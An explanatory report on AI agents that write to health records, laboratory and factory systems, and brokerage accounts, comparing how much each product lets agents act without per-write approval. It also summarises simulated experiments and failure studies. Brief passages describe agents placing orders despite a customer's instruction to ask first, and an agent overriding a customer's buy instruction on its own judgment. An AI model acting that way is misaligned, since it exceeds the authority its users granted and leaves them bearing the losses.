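In September Oracle extended the agent to nurses in US hospitals. TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses* describes "voice-enabled discrete charting", which lets a nurse fill in structured parts of the chart by speaking. A nurse might say that a patient's blood pressure is 128 over 76, and the software would put the two numbers into the right fields. Other software can act on such fields more easily than on free text. It could raise an alarm at a low blood pressure, for instance, so a misheard number may have consequences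 before anyone rereads the chart. The article does not say whether the nurse must confirm the value on the screen before the system saves it.

Oracle says on its product page that its agents can automate data entry and the routing of information, but describes scheduling as "planned".

### Heidi and work across several systems

Heidi started as an AI scribe that turned conversations with patients into notes. It doesn't own the health-record system, so its agents must work with the software each practice already has. *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026) covers the version that went on sale in October.

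A clinician gives Heidi II a task in plain language, such as preparing the charts for tomorrow's appointments or finding patients who are overdue for a screening test. The agent makes a plan, carries it out in the practice's software and presents drafts for the clinician to sign. It can operate the screens of the calendar, health record, patient portal and email inbox. Clinicians and administrators can also save a task as a "Routine" that runs on a schedule for a whole list of patients. A Routine doesn't change the agent's authority, but it means one instruction can produce dozens of drafts that someone has to read.

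All the usage figures come from Heidi. The company says that it supports 2.8 million patient interactions a week, and that its scribe identifies about 10 million follow-up tasks from them. That second figure counts tasks that the scribe identifies, not tasks that Heidi's new agents have completed, although the headline describes them as tasks that the agents "execute". Heidi has not published how many tasks were completed, or how many drafts clinicians corrected or rejected.

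### Where agents act without a clinician's approval

On paper, the later phases of Utah's trials give agents the most authority. The clearest example among agents already at work is more limited. At Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals, AI agents in the call centre cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents*. The report doesn't mention anyone approving each change, which would be hard to do during a phone call, so the agents appear to have standing permission to make them. Advocate Health's infusion scheduling may be another example, but HLTH does not say how much of it staff approve.

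Changing an appointment is safer than changing a prescription, and a patient on the phone can correct a wrong date at once. But if an agent cancels the wrong patient's infusion, that patient may miss a treatment.

Epic's imaging tool puts a medical finding in the chart, so it would be a more significant case if no one approves its entries, but that is unproven.

### What the adoption figures count

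Epic said in March 2026 that more than 85% of its customers used its AI "in some capacity". The customers are organisations, so a hospital where one department reads AI summaries could count as much as one where every physician uses Art. The figure is therefore little help in estimating how many agents write to the record. Counts for individual products are more useful. In February, over 200 organisations used Penny to automate billing processes and at least seven used AI Charting, which had just come out. But these counts don't include how many entries the tools prepared or who approved them.

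Staff surveys have a similar limit. TechTarget cites a 2026 Elsevier report in which 57% of physicians and 41% of nurses used AI tools for work, but this use can include asking a chatbot about a drug.

Early in 2026, Eric Shelley, an executive at Northwestern Medicine, told Becker's Hospital Review that for high-stakes clinical work "we're still in the first inning". An executive at Mass General Brigham said the organization had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. Both comments predate Heidi II, Connectors and Oracle's tools for nurses, but most products launched since then still leave the signature to a clinician or don't specify who approves the write.

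| Product | What it writes | Authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, Utah | Renewals of existing prescriptions | Per-write approval; standing permission in later phases | Pilot, in first phase in August 2026; 12-month term ended in October, no extension announced |
| Nolla Health, Utah | New prescriptions for acne creams | Per-write approval by two physicians at first | Authorised pilot |
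| Epic Art | Notes, orders, messages about test results | Draft for sign-off | In use; AI Charting released in February 2026 |
| Epic Penny | Billing codes, approval requests, appeals | Staff involvement not specified; independent work planned | In use at over 200 organisations |
| Epic Emmie | Appointments | The patient's request; further approval not specified | In use |
| Epic imaging follow-up | Incidental findings and appointments | Not established | In use, according to Epic |
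| Epic Agent Factory | Infusion scheduling and patient messages at Advocate Health | Not specified | Early deployments |
| Epic Connectors | Tasks in other companies' applications | Not specified | Launched in October 2026; distribution through Showroom from March 2027 |
| Epic incoming MCP | Functions not specified | Not specified | Planned for 2027 |
| Epic agents for routine visits | Not specified | Not specified | Under exploration |
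| Oracle order creation | Orders | Not specified | Added in 2026 |
| Oracle billing codes | Codes for clinicians' fees | Draft for sign-off | Announced in August 2026 |
| Oracle charting for nurses | Structured chart entries | Nurse dictates; further confirmation not specified | Available in US hospitals since September 2026 |
| Heidi II | Chart preparation and messages | Draft for sign-off | On sale since October 2026 |
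| Intermountain call-centre agents | Changes to appointments | Apparently standing permission | In routine use |

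## What do agents write in laboratories and factories today?

Tulip, a factory software vendor, has AI agents in open beta and publishes a list of what they can change in its product. LabVantage and Siemens describe their agents in more general terms and don't name any laboratory or plant that lets the agents write to its records. Researchers have gone further and let agents run machines. Two experiments from 2026, both in simulation, show how that can work and how it can fail.

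### LabVantage's tools for laboratories

LabVantage's CORTEX is a platform for running agents alongside a LIMS. Agents act only through vetted tools, such as the "register sample" tool mentioned earlier. Permissions, security rules and logging apply when an agent calls a tool, so they also cover agents the laboratory adds later.

LabVantage suggests dividing the work among specialised agents. One requests a test run, another confirms that an instrument is free and books it, and a third collects the results and drafts a report. The request and the booking appear to take effect at once, since LabVantage mentions no approval step for them.

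A wrong booking mainly wastes instrument time, but a wrongly registered sample can do more harm. If an agent registers a tube under the wrong batch number, the LIMS will file all of the tube's results under that batch, even if the measurements are accurate.

LabVantage advises laboratories to start small. Its example is a toolkit for reviewing stability studies, which track how a product holds up in storage. The toolkit only summarises data at first, but the laboratory can later add data entry, verification and "electronic signature triggers". LabVantage does not explain what these triggers do. If the agent asks a person to sign, its work remains a draft for sign-off. If the agent can apply the signature itself, and the signature releases a result, it has standing permission to make the most important write in the laboratory.

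It is also unclear whose permissions apply when one agent passes work to another. LabVantage calls an agent a "governed end user" of the LIMS, but also "another class of orchestrator", which suggests a program that directs other programs. NIST's work on agent identity has not settled this either.

### What Tulip's agents can change

Tulip's customers build apps that operators use on the shop floor. To create an agent, they write a goal and instructions and choose its tools, in an editor that requires no programming. Tulip lists what agents can then read and change:

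| Part of Tulip | Read | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tables, which hold records such as defects | Yes, except files and images | Yes |
| Shop-floor stations and their interfaces | Yes | Yes |
| Users, user groups and roles | Yes | Yes |
| Analytics | Yes | Yes |
| Apps | Yes | No |
| Automations, functions, variables, import and export | No | No |

The tables matter most here because a manufacturer can keep its production, inspection and defect data in them. An agent that edits a record may therefore be changing a part's official status.

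An agent with access to users and roles could widen someone's rights. In the platform's main chat, the agent can do only what both its tools and the user's permissions allow. An administrator's agent could still give the wrong person a role, since administrators are allowed to assign roles.

The one exception to this double limit is when a builder places an agent's chat window inside an app. Operators have no separate set of permissions there, so the agent can do anything its tools allow. By default, operators, the workers with the fewest rights, can use agents only through these windows because they cannot open the main chat.

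Apps already recorded data on an operator's behalf in this way before agents arrived. But a button in an app makes a change that its builder chose in advance, whereas an agent decides which record to change and how. For example, a builder might give an agent a tool for updating the defects table so that operators can correct typing errors. An operator could then ask the agent to mark a cracked part as acceptable, and the agent's instructions would be the only safeguard. Tulip makes the builder responsible for limiting the tools and testing the agent before publishing the app.

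Tulip does not describe a person approving individual writes. An agent with a write tool therefore seems to have standing permission to write, although in a chat it normally acts only after a user makes a request.

Tulip logs these writes fairly well. The history of a table record shows the user, agent and conversation behind each change, so an investigator can look up what the user asked for. For changes to a station or another asset, the activity feed shows the action and the user who ran the agent, but Tulip does not mention an agent ID there.

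Tulip's model aliases may make it harder to find out which model made a change. An alias always points to the best model available, so an agent's model can change without anybody at the factory editing the agent. The chat window shows the current model, but Tulip does not list the model among the details in the record history.

The aliases also complicate testing, because a pass with one model does not show how the next will behave. Tulip's *AI Agent building best practices* recommends starting with 5 to 10 test prompts that have known answers, including cases with missing data and requests outside the agent's task. That is a reasonable start for an agent that writes shift summaries, but not enough for one that can scrap parts. If the steps of a task never vary, Tulip recommends using a conventional automation instead of an agent.

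Agents can also reach other companies' software through connectors, which are functions that exchange data with systems such as SAP's business software. Tulip says that if a connector fails, the agent will often retry or try a different method. This is useful for looking up a stock level. But if the connector places purchase orders, a retry could create a duplicate, as with the potassium order. Trying a different method could be worse, because the second function may not recognize the request key that prevents duplicates in the first.

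### Deciding what happens to a defective part

Tulip's suggested uses include an agent that checks past data and then sends defective items to rework or scrap. Tulip's *AI Automations for Defect Management* shows a simpler version in a demonstration, not in a customer's working system.

When someone enters a new defect, a conventional automation sends the record to a language model and asks for a one-word answer: rework, scrap, use-as-is or question. The model is instructed to answer "rework" for assembly problems and uneven edges, "use-as-is" for minor flaws such as scratches, and "scrap" for bent or broken parts. The automation changes the defect's status to match the answer and sends an email. If the answer is "question", a person decides.

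The model takes only one step, so it is hardly an agent, but it does decide what happens to a part under a standing permission. Limiting it to four answers prevents it from inventing a status, but does not ensure that a person sees the difficult cases, because the model decides which cases are difficult. If an operator types "scratch" for a crack, the entry gives the model no reason to refer the case to a person, and the part may end up in a product. If the model wrongly chooses scrap, the factory loses a good part, which cannot be recovered once it is shredded.

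### Tulip's MCP server

Agents built elsewhere can reach Tulip through its MCP server, which has 71 tools. Tulip's instructions, as copied in the online directory entry Glama's *Tulip MCP Server*, divide the tools into three categories:

| Category | What the tools do | On by default | Token permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only (30 tools) | List and fetch tables, records, stations, users and other data | Yes | For example, tables:read or stations:read |
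| Write | Create and change entries; createTable and updateTable are examples | No | For example, tables:write |
| Admin | Delete or archive entries, create users | No | Read access is not enough to delete a record |

A factory can switch on a single tool, a whole category of tools, or the tools for one kind of data. Choosing "station", for example, turns on the tools that read and change stations, but not those that delete them.

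The access token separately limits what the agent can do. Tulip says that if the token only allows reading tables, the server returns an error when the agent tries to create or delete a record. The permissions Tulip suggests for a first token are all read-only, except one for signing web links.

Tulip's published instructions differ on which tools the server enables by default. The copy at Glama lists only the read-only tools as enabled, while a Tulip set-up page lists "read-only and table tools". Some table tools can write, so a factory that never changed this setting may have given its agent more authority than it intended. A token with only read permissions would prevent the agent from writing either way.

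The token's key and secret are stored in a configuration file and are much like the static API keys that NIST warned about. A token for a whole account can also give access to several workspaces, so an agent meant for the test area might be able to change the live factory.

Tulip warns that enabling more than about 40 tools can confuse the model. A factory that enables all 71 may therefore get an agent that can do more but is also more likely to pick the wrong tool. Tulip also describes setting up many new stations from a chat, where one misread instruction could affect all of them.

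### Siemens Opcenter

Siemens sells an MES called Opcenter. The company's blog post *AI*, about a talk at the Hannover Messe trade fair, describes agents that can "plan, check and act" on factory data.

Most of the examples in the post do not involve a write. In one, the system detects an anomaly, works out whether the process, a supplier or the material caused it, and shows an operator or planner the next step. In "autonomous production planning", the system changes the schedule when a shipment of parts is late. This is a write, because the schedule determines what the machines make next. Siemens does not specify whether a planner approves the new schedule, or which entries in Opcenter an agent may change.

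The company says some of its own projects, and some with Nvidia and Accenture, are already substantially reducing costs, but it gives no figures. An academic survey by Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Agentic AI*, however, found that industrial uses of agents "remain at an early stage" and often rely on predefined workflows.

Ren and colleagues rank industrial agents on five levels of capability. Agents at the lowest level look things up and draft reports while people make the decisions. Agents at the second level complete well-defined tasks within set procedures but need a person when something unexpected happens. Tulip's defect demonstration is roughly at this level. Agents at the highest levels work across several processes and improve themselves, which is far beyond anything Tulip or Siemens describes. Ren and colleagues also warn that errors can damage equipment or disrupt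 production if nothing reliably checks an agent's decisions before they take effect.

### Where a record becomes a machine setting

An MES entry usually takes effect only when a person or another program acts on it. If an agent marks a batch for rework by mistake, the quality manager may have hours to notice. A machine setting changes the physical process directly. If an agent raises a reactor's temperature set point, the controller may open the steam valve within seconds, and correcting the number later will not reverse the reaction.

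The effect of a write depends on what reads the entry. Suppose a recipe in a manufacturing execution system (MES) says to heat a mixture to 80 °C, and an agent changes the value to 180. If an operator types the temperature into the machine, the number will probably look odd to them. If the control system loads the recipe automatically, the agent has changed the machine's setting by editing a record. A factory therefore has to trace where each field goes before it decides whether an agent may write to it. For example, Tulip's list of things agents can change includes table records but not machine settings, yet an agent could change a setting by editing a table from which a machine takes its values.

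Agents can also operate machines directly. Many machines make their functions available to other software through OPC UA, an industrial communication standard. A machine's OPC UA server provides its data and its "methods", which are functions an agent can call to start physical actions such as moving a plate or inserting a part.

The paper by Köhle and colleagues, described next, cites two trials on real equipment. In one, Hofmann and colleagues had language models control machines through OPC UA. In the other, Zhao and colleagues deployed a system of agents on a shop floor.

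### Agents on a simulated assembly line

Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, gave agents control of a small simulated assembly line through MCP and OPC UA. The researchers, who work at Siemens, modelled the line on a real demonstration laboratory. It makes plates with up to five wooden blocks. A hexagonal conveyor carries the plates between six modules. One dispenses plates, two insert blocks, and the others inspect the product, remove blocks from faulty plates and hand over finished ones for delivery.

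Each module had an MCP server that turned its OPC UA methods into tools. Before every step, conventional software gave the model the plates' locations and hid any tool that could not work then. For instance, an agent could not inspect a plate that was not yet in the inspection module. This filter ruled out impossible actions, but an agent could still insert the wrong block.

Köhle and colleagues compared three ways of organising the work. In the first, a single agent controlled everything. In the second, a coordinator ran the conveyor and directed a specialist agent for each module. In the third, the specialists messaged each other without a coordinator. All three used Gemma 4 31B, an open model that ran on one graphics card. Each arrangement attempted nine production orders ten times, and the table shows how often it completed them.

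| Order | Single agent | Coordinator | Specialists only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simpler orders, including an empty magazine and a defective block | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two orders at once | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All blocks in one assembly module defective | 100% | 20% | 90% |
| Assembly module reports inserting blocks but does not | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Conveyor reports moving a plate but does not | 40% | 100% | 50% |
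| Average over all nine orders | 93% | 87% | 93% |

The last two faults are silent because the machine reports success although nothing has happened. A fixed program would continue with the next step unless a programmer had foreseen the problem. The agents had no rules for these faults either, but they could compare the machine's report with the state of the line.

When all the blocks in one module were defective, the single agent tried the other assembly module in every run. The coordinator usually kept sending the plate back and forth between assembly and inspection until time ran out. Even its two successful runs took at least 258 tool calls, when an agent that knew about the fault would have needed only 18. In a simulation, the loop wastes only computing time, but on a real line it would also use up blocks and delay other orders.

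The blocked conveyor produced the opposite result. The coordinator, whose job was mainly routing, sent the plate round the other way in all ten runs, while the single agent mostly got stuck retrying. Köhle and colleagues suggest that the single agent struggled because it had to handle routing, assembly and inspection together. With only ten runs per order, a gap between 90% and 100% could easily be chance, but the gap between 40% and 100% is unlikely to be.

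The agents depended on accurate information about the line. When the researchers stopped supplying it, the single agent's average success rate fell from 93% to 88%, and its success rate with the blocked conveyor fell from 40% to 20%. It could no longer tell a broken machine from its own tracking error. The simulation always provided each plate's location, but a factory would need sensors, which can fail.

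The success rate, which counts finished orders, also leaves out the wrong or wasteful actions agents take along the way. A factory would want to know about those too.

As an alternative, Köhle and colleagues propose keeping the agent away from the live machines. It would work out a sequence of steps in the simulation, and the resulting program would run on the line only after an engineer had reviewed and approved it. The approved program would be fixed, so engineers could test it in the usual way. But it would lose the agents' most impressive ability in this experiment, which was adapting to faults that appeared during production.

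### Testing an action before taking it

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, kept the agent in charge during operation but put a check between its decision and the plant. Their system deals with faults in plants that process liquids and chemicals, where a weak pump or a stuck valve may need a response before anyone can repair it. It works in six steps:

1. Conventional software detects a fault from the sensor readings.
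2. A language model receives a description of the fault and the relevant part of a database on the plant's equipment, permitted states and limits. It chooses the state that the plant should move to.
3. A further call to the model turns this into actions, such as switching on a pump or lowering a set point.
4. A simulation of the plant tries out the actions.
5. Fixed rules check the outcome. The plant has to reach the chosen state in time, without exceeding its limits or violating an interlock, which is a rule that blocks dangerous combinations of actions.
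6. If the check fails, the system tells the model why and asks again. If no acceptable plan emerges in time, a conventional safety system takes over.

This check can catch more than the tool filter on the assembly line. For example, a simulation can show in advance that opening a valve, though possible, would overflow a tank two minutes later.

Vyas and colleagues tested the system on two simulated plants. One was modelled on a laboratory rig in Hamburg with four tanks and two pumps, the other on a cooled chemical reactor. They ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, which are far behind the best models of 2026.

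On the four-tank plant, GPT-4.1-mini handled all 50 runs across five faults, and GPT-4o-mini handled 41. (The paper's totals of 60 and 51 out of 60 include ten more runs per model, in which there was apparently no fault.) On the reactor, which had three possible faults, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23.

GPT-4o-mini's mistakes on the four-tank plant were mostly unnecessary actions. It never left out a pump or valve that the plan required. But when the main pump was wearing out, the model often switched that pump on along with the right equipment, and 71 of its 184 activations with that fault were wrong. Vyas and colleagues suggest limiting the model to the equipment in the selected plan. A conventional program could enforce this, much as a server can refuse a drug order for a patient whose chart isn't open.

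Feedback from the check helped the models correct some errors but not others. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini found a safe response in all ten runs, after about two corrections on average. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four runs and never recovered after the check rejected its first proposal.

Vyas and colleagues counted a reactor run as failed whenever the conventional safety system had to take over, even if the plant kept running, so the failures were less serious than they sound. The success rates do not measure how often the check approves a harmful action, which would matter at least as much to a factory operator.

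Even a successful recovery can involve a choice that a manager might want to make. In one fault, deposits build up in the reactor, so it loses heat more slowly. The model reduced the inflow, which kept the temperature safe but lowered production. The choice between running slowly and stopping for cleaning depends on orders and deadlines that the system did not account for.

The system took an average of 33 to 52 seconds per run, depending on the plant and the model, and each model decision took two to four seconds. That is fast enough for a tank that fills over several minutes but much too slow for equipment that has to react in milliseconds, which conventional controllers and safety systems would still control.

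The check relies on the simulation being accurate. In these tests the plant was also simulated, so the predictions were probably more accurate than they would be for real equipment. A real pump may deliver less than the model assumes, and the check could then approve a plan that fails. Vyas and colleagues also point out that the simulation can test responses only to faults that somebody has already modelled. However, an agent would be most useful to a plant when a fault occurs that nobody foresaw.

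## What do agents do in trading accounts today?

Robinhood, a US online broker, lets private customers give an AI agent real money to trade with, and they don't have to approve each trade. Several competitors offer similar products, which differ in how much the language model decides and which orders the platform's software blocks.

### Connecting an outside agent to Robinhood

Robinhood launched Agentic Trading on 27 May 2026 as a beta for customers who already used an agent from another company. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a Robinhood product executive, told Fortune (2026) that the company wanted to learn from these early adopters.

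Robinhood runs an MCP server, which customers connect to an AI product such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok by adding the server's link. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the customer then logs in to Robinhood on a desktop computer to authorise the agent and opens a separate "agentic" account, which requires an ordinary Robinhood account in good standing. The customer moves money into the new account, and the agent can trade only in that account.

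The agent can see the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, not just the one set aside for it. Someone who sets aside $500 for the agent may therefore reveal a $200,000 portfolio to the company that runs the model, and that company's terms then govern the data.

An early version of Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools. Seven look up information, such as a share price or the cash available. The other three simulate, place and cancel orders. If a customer types "Buy $200 of Ford stock", the agent might search for Ford's ticker symbol, get the price, check the cash, simulate the order, read any warnings and then place it. The page describes no rule that makes the agent run the simulation first, so an agent could place the order without it.

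Robinhood (2026) promised a push notification for every trade, a live activity feed and a button that disconnects the agent. The notification usually arrives after the order has gone through, too late to prevent a mistake. The button can prevent the next order, but it may not stop one that is already waiting, such as an order to buy if the price falls to $10. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested a different agent before its release, states that disabling the agent does not cancel orders that Robinhood has already received. A customer who disconnects the agent may therefore also need to check the list of open orders.

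At launch, Robinhood let agents trade only shares. It added options soon afterwards and then crypto. By November, according to the comparison site Finder, an agent could buy shares and sell those it held, but could not bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares. It also could not place options orders that combine several contracts, or transfer, stake or lend crypto. Futures were still unavailable, as were event contracts, which pay out depending on an outcome such as an election result. Even simple options make mistakes more expensive, because an option can lose most of its value overnight or expire worthless. A customer whose agent buys the wrong company's shares can usually sell them the next day for about the same price.

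### Whether the customer approves each trade

Robinhood warns that an outside agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask.

A customer who wants to approve each trade may have no reliable way to require it. In November, Finder reported that Robinhood was still rolling out trade approvals for outside agents and that some customers did not have them. These customers can write "ask me before every trade" in their instructions, but if the model fails to follow this instruction, the agent can still place orders. Some AI apps show a confirmation request before calling a tool, which would help, although many people click through such requests or turn them off.

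### Robinhood's own agents

On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which customers can set up in the app without an outside AI product. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a user named an agent, chose one of three models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gave it instructions in plain English. These agents also trade from a separate account.

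Roberts describes confirmation of each trade as something customers can choose. But according to Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, approvals are on by default. Customers who never change the settings therefore have per-write approval, and those who switch approvals off give the agent a standing permission.

Customers can also limit the size of each trade the agent makes, but this doesn't necessarily stop it from repeating a mistaken trade. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops, which will let agents trade continuously or on a schedule. Roberts wrote about Loops as if it were available, but at the end of October the product page still listed it as "coming soon". The employee test terms from July allowed automations to run as often as once a minute. US stock exchanges are normally open for six and a half hours a day, or 390 minutes. An automation that wrongly bought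 $100 of a share every minute would spend $39,000 in a day, if the account held that much, without breaking a limit of $100 per trade.

The separate account is the more dependable safeguard because it works even if the model misunderstands everything. Lobstar Wilde, a bot that mistakenly gave away about $250,000 in crypto in February, had access to all its holdings. However, the test terms also covered margin accounts, which trade with borrowed money, so a customer can lose more than they put in.

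### Choosing trades or writing rules

One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a share "every time the price decreases 2% or more in 1 day". This leaves unclear whether the drop is measured from the previous day's close or from that morning's opening price. It also leaves unclear whether the customer wants one purchase or two if the price falls by 2%, recovers and falls again.

An agent that handles the instruction itself has to settle these questions each time it checks the market. On Monday it might measure from the previous close, and on Tuesday from the opening price. It can also consider things the customer never mentioned, such as a fraud the company has just reported, and hold off buying. Some customers would welcome that, but others would see it as a failure to follow their instruction.

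A language model can also turn the instruction into a fixed rule, which conventional software then runs. For example, the rule might be to buy $100 of the share if its price is at least 2% below yesterday's close and the account has not already bought it today. The model has to interpret the instruction only once, and the customer can check the rule for mistakes before any money moves.

SoFi's Composer, launched in late June after SoFi acquired Composer Securities, works in this second way. According to Finder, customers set the rules and can backtest them, which means checking what they would have earned at past prices. AI can help write the strategy, but once the strategy is running, Composer is closer to the rule-based trading programs that predate language models than to an agent. Köhle and colleagues proposed much the same arrangement for their assembly line, with an engineer approving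 a fixed program before it ran.

The broker Public began rolling out a product called Agents on 31 March. Customers check the instructions and approve each agent before it starts. Finder's descriptions do not make clear whether a model then decides on each trade or software follows fixed conditions.

### How the platforms compare

In August, Finder compared the disclosures of five platforms. The table combines that comparison with Finder's other articles, Roberts's report and Robinhood's own pages. Every product in the table is available to customers except Kraken's, which was still a plan in July.

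| Product | Who supplies the agent | What the customer approves | Limits | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agent | The customer | Each trade, if they ask for it; enforced approvals still rolling out | Separate account | Customer |
| Robinhood Agents | Robinhood, with a model from OpenAI or Anthropic | Each trade, unless they switch approvals off | Separate account; limit on trade size | Customer |
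| Public Agents | Public | Each agent before it starts | Actions stay within Public's system; no cap on amounts described | Customer |
| SoFi Composer | SoFi | The rules before they run | The rules themselves | Customer |
| Coinbase for Agents | The customer | Approval of each trade not specified | Separate sub-account; caps on capital and trade size; list of permitted assets | Customer |
| Webull MCP server | The customer | Not specified | No separate account described | Customer |
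| Kraken | Not specified | A "human in the loop", details not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Roberts lists Public among the firms that let customers connect their own agents through MCP, while Finder describes Public's AI as confined to the app. Public may well offer both.

Coinbase, a crypto exchange, launched its product on 11 June and compares it to giving the agent a gift card. Its limits are the most detailed in the table. If an agent has a cap of $1,000 on capital and $50 on each trade, and can trade only bitcoin, it can still misread an instruction and buy at the wrong moment, but it can't put everything into an obscure coin. An order for $500 should also fail, however the model interpreted the customer's instruction.

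Webull's server, by contrast, connects an agent to the customer's main account, so a mistake could affect the whole portfolio. The agent can also trade more kinds of assets than at Robinhood, including futures. The customer's choice of AI product and its settings matter more than at Coinbase, because they may be the main protection against a bad order.

### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

Under the terms of all the available products, customers bear their trading losses. Webull makes customers solely responsible for verifying order details and accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions. Public makes customers responsible for judging whether a strategy suits them. SoFi's terms state that the investor makes the ultimate decision on every trade, even though the rules run automatically.

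Coinbase also sells Coinbase Advisor, which is registered with the SEC as an investment adviser and has a fiduciary duty to act in the customer's interest. It needs the customer's approval before it acts. Even so, its terms make customers fully responsible for their own trading, according to Finder.

Robinhood says that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. This is easier to accept for an agent that the customer brings from elsewhere than for Robinhood Agents, where Robinhood offers the choice of models and builds the tools and the interface. In the terms for its employee test, Robinhood called the agent a "first-party experience" that runs on another company's model.

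Roberts reports that Robinhood compares an agent's suggestions and actions to advice from a friend or the internet. The comparison fits suggestions, which a customer can ignore, but an agent that places orders is more like a friend with access to the account. Roberts considers the legal liability unclear, and members of Congress have asked the SEC about it, so a broker's terms may not settle every case.

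The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 for cash, if a US broker fails and customers' assets are missing. It does not cover losses from a fall in a share's value, whether a person or an AI agent chose to buy it.

A customer can still dispute a trade. Robinhood says that its support team can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. It should have the data to do this for an in-app agent, since the employee test terms say that Robinhood logs the user's prompts and the agent's output and actions. With an outside agent, the conversation takes place in another company's product. If a customer asked for $200 of Ford stock and the agent ordered $2,000, Robinhood would have the order, but it has not explained how it would get the original request. Customers who use an outside agent would do well to save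 their conversations.

### How much agents trade

Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic accounts in late September. Finder cites a later company figure of about 200,000 accounts and more than $1.6 billion in trades. Robinhood had 28.9 million customers with funded accounts at the end of October (Robinhood, 2026), so about 0.7% of them had opened an account for an agent. Some of the agentic accounts may never have traded.

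Agents' share of the trading is smaller still. Robinhood's customers traded $14.8 billion in shares on an average day in October. Agents' trades since May totaled about a ninth of one such day's trading, or roughly 0.1% of the broker's share trading over the whole period. The comparison is rough because the agents' total may include options and crypto. That total is about $8,000 per account, counting both purchases and sales, so an agent with $1,000 could reach it by buying and selling everything four times.

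Roberts also reports that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day. This figure probably counts tool calls, most of which may be requests for prices and balances. They can't all be trades, because twenty days at that rate would produce nearly 600 million trades, each worth less than $3 even if they accounted for the full $1.6 billion. The figure comes to about 200 a day for each of the 150,000 accounts, which is plausible for software that keeps checking the market.

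The companies expect much more. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told CNBC that the goal is for "every capability a human can do" to be available to an agent. Kraken has said that agentic trading will be at the core of its next app. These plans don't show how many customers will want to use an agent. If many do, their agents might all buy or sell the same shares at once. That danger depends on how many agents there are and how similarly they behave.

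### Banks, funds and exchanges

Tenev describes Robinhood's new products as "tools once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms". This description is not evidence that any of these institutions lets a language model place orders. Quant firms trade on mathematical models, but these can be conventional algorithms.

A bank or fund that says it uses AI agents in trading may use them only to summarise company reports or draft orders for a trader to send. The permissions in the order management system would show whether the agents can do more. An investor could ask the fund whether the agent's account can send orders or only create them, and whether it can change its own limits.

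The same questions apply to an exchange, which could use a language model to look for suspicious patterns in its data without giving the model power to cancel a trade or suspend trading in a share.

### Whether agents trade well

Robinhood's figures for accounts, trades and tool calls do not show whether customers made money. Finder cites an academic review that found trading agents can hallucinate and that false or unverified data can influence their decisions. Either fault could lead to bad trades, but the review does not show how often this happens in brokerage accounts.

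It is much easier to test whether an agent places the orders its instructions call for than whether its trades earn a good return. A tester could give an agent several hundred instructions in a simulated account and check whether it chose the right share, kept to the limits and asked for approval when told to. This test would not measure returns, because an agent can follow its instructions and still lose money, or buy the wrong share and profit by luck.

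Returns are difficult to test, partly because backtests can overstate how well a language model trades. If a model trained on texts published up to the end of 2025 is tested as if it were January 2024, its training data may include which companies did well that year. Hiding names and dates helps only partly, since the model may still recognise a company from its results. A fixed rule has no training data, so it is easier to backtest, but whoever wrote it may have chosen it because it would have worked in the past. Robinhood suggests that customers backtest a strategy and then have an agent carry it out, but the agent may depart from the strategy that was tested.

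Trading with real money from today onwards avoids this problem, but it takes a long time to tell skill from luck. Suppose an agent can beat the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, which would be excellent, and its lead or lag typically varies by 20 points from year to year. Over *n* years, the uncertainty in its average lead is 20/√*n* points. It would take 64 years for the 5-point lead to be twice the uncertainty, a common standard for ruling out luck. Over three months, the agent would trail the market about 45% of the time. Running many copies at once shows how consistently the model behaves, but it doesn't remove the need for a long test, because all the copies trade in the same market.

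Costs are easier to predict. Robinhood planned to offer the cheapest of its three models free until the end of 2026, and charges for the others according to use. Its executives told Roberts that the cost would be negligible for most transactions. That may be true of a single order, but an agent that watches the market also uses the model when it doesn't trade. If the agent checked the market seven times each trading day at 5 cents a check, it would cost about $88 a year. That is negligible for a $50,000 account, but with a $500 account the agent would have to earn almost 18% a year to cover its cost.

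## How do agents get writes wrong without an attacker?

An agent can make a wrong write even when its instructions are clear and nobody is trying to mislead it. These errors fall into six types, and a single run can contain several of them. The most systematic tests use simulated health records, and the best-known accidents happened at software companies and in a crypto wallet.

### Six types of failure

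A write with the right content can go to the wrong target, as when the agent ordered potassium for patient 4417 instead of 4471. A language model copies a patient number as a string of characters, and a long task may include several similar numbers. Staff also enter orders in the wrong chart, but a nurse who knows the patient may notice. *Clinical Agents Don't Care* tested whether agents flag mismatched patient identities. Six models copied diagnosis codes from the headers of emergency visits into patients' records, ten visits at a time, and could enter "UNKNOWN" if unsure. The researchers then tampered with one visit in the batch. GPT-4.1 flagged a header from a different patient in only 17.4% of runs, and never flagged a changed age or a record number with one wrong digit. GPT-5-chat flagged none of the mismatches. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may catch more of these errors.

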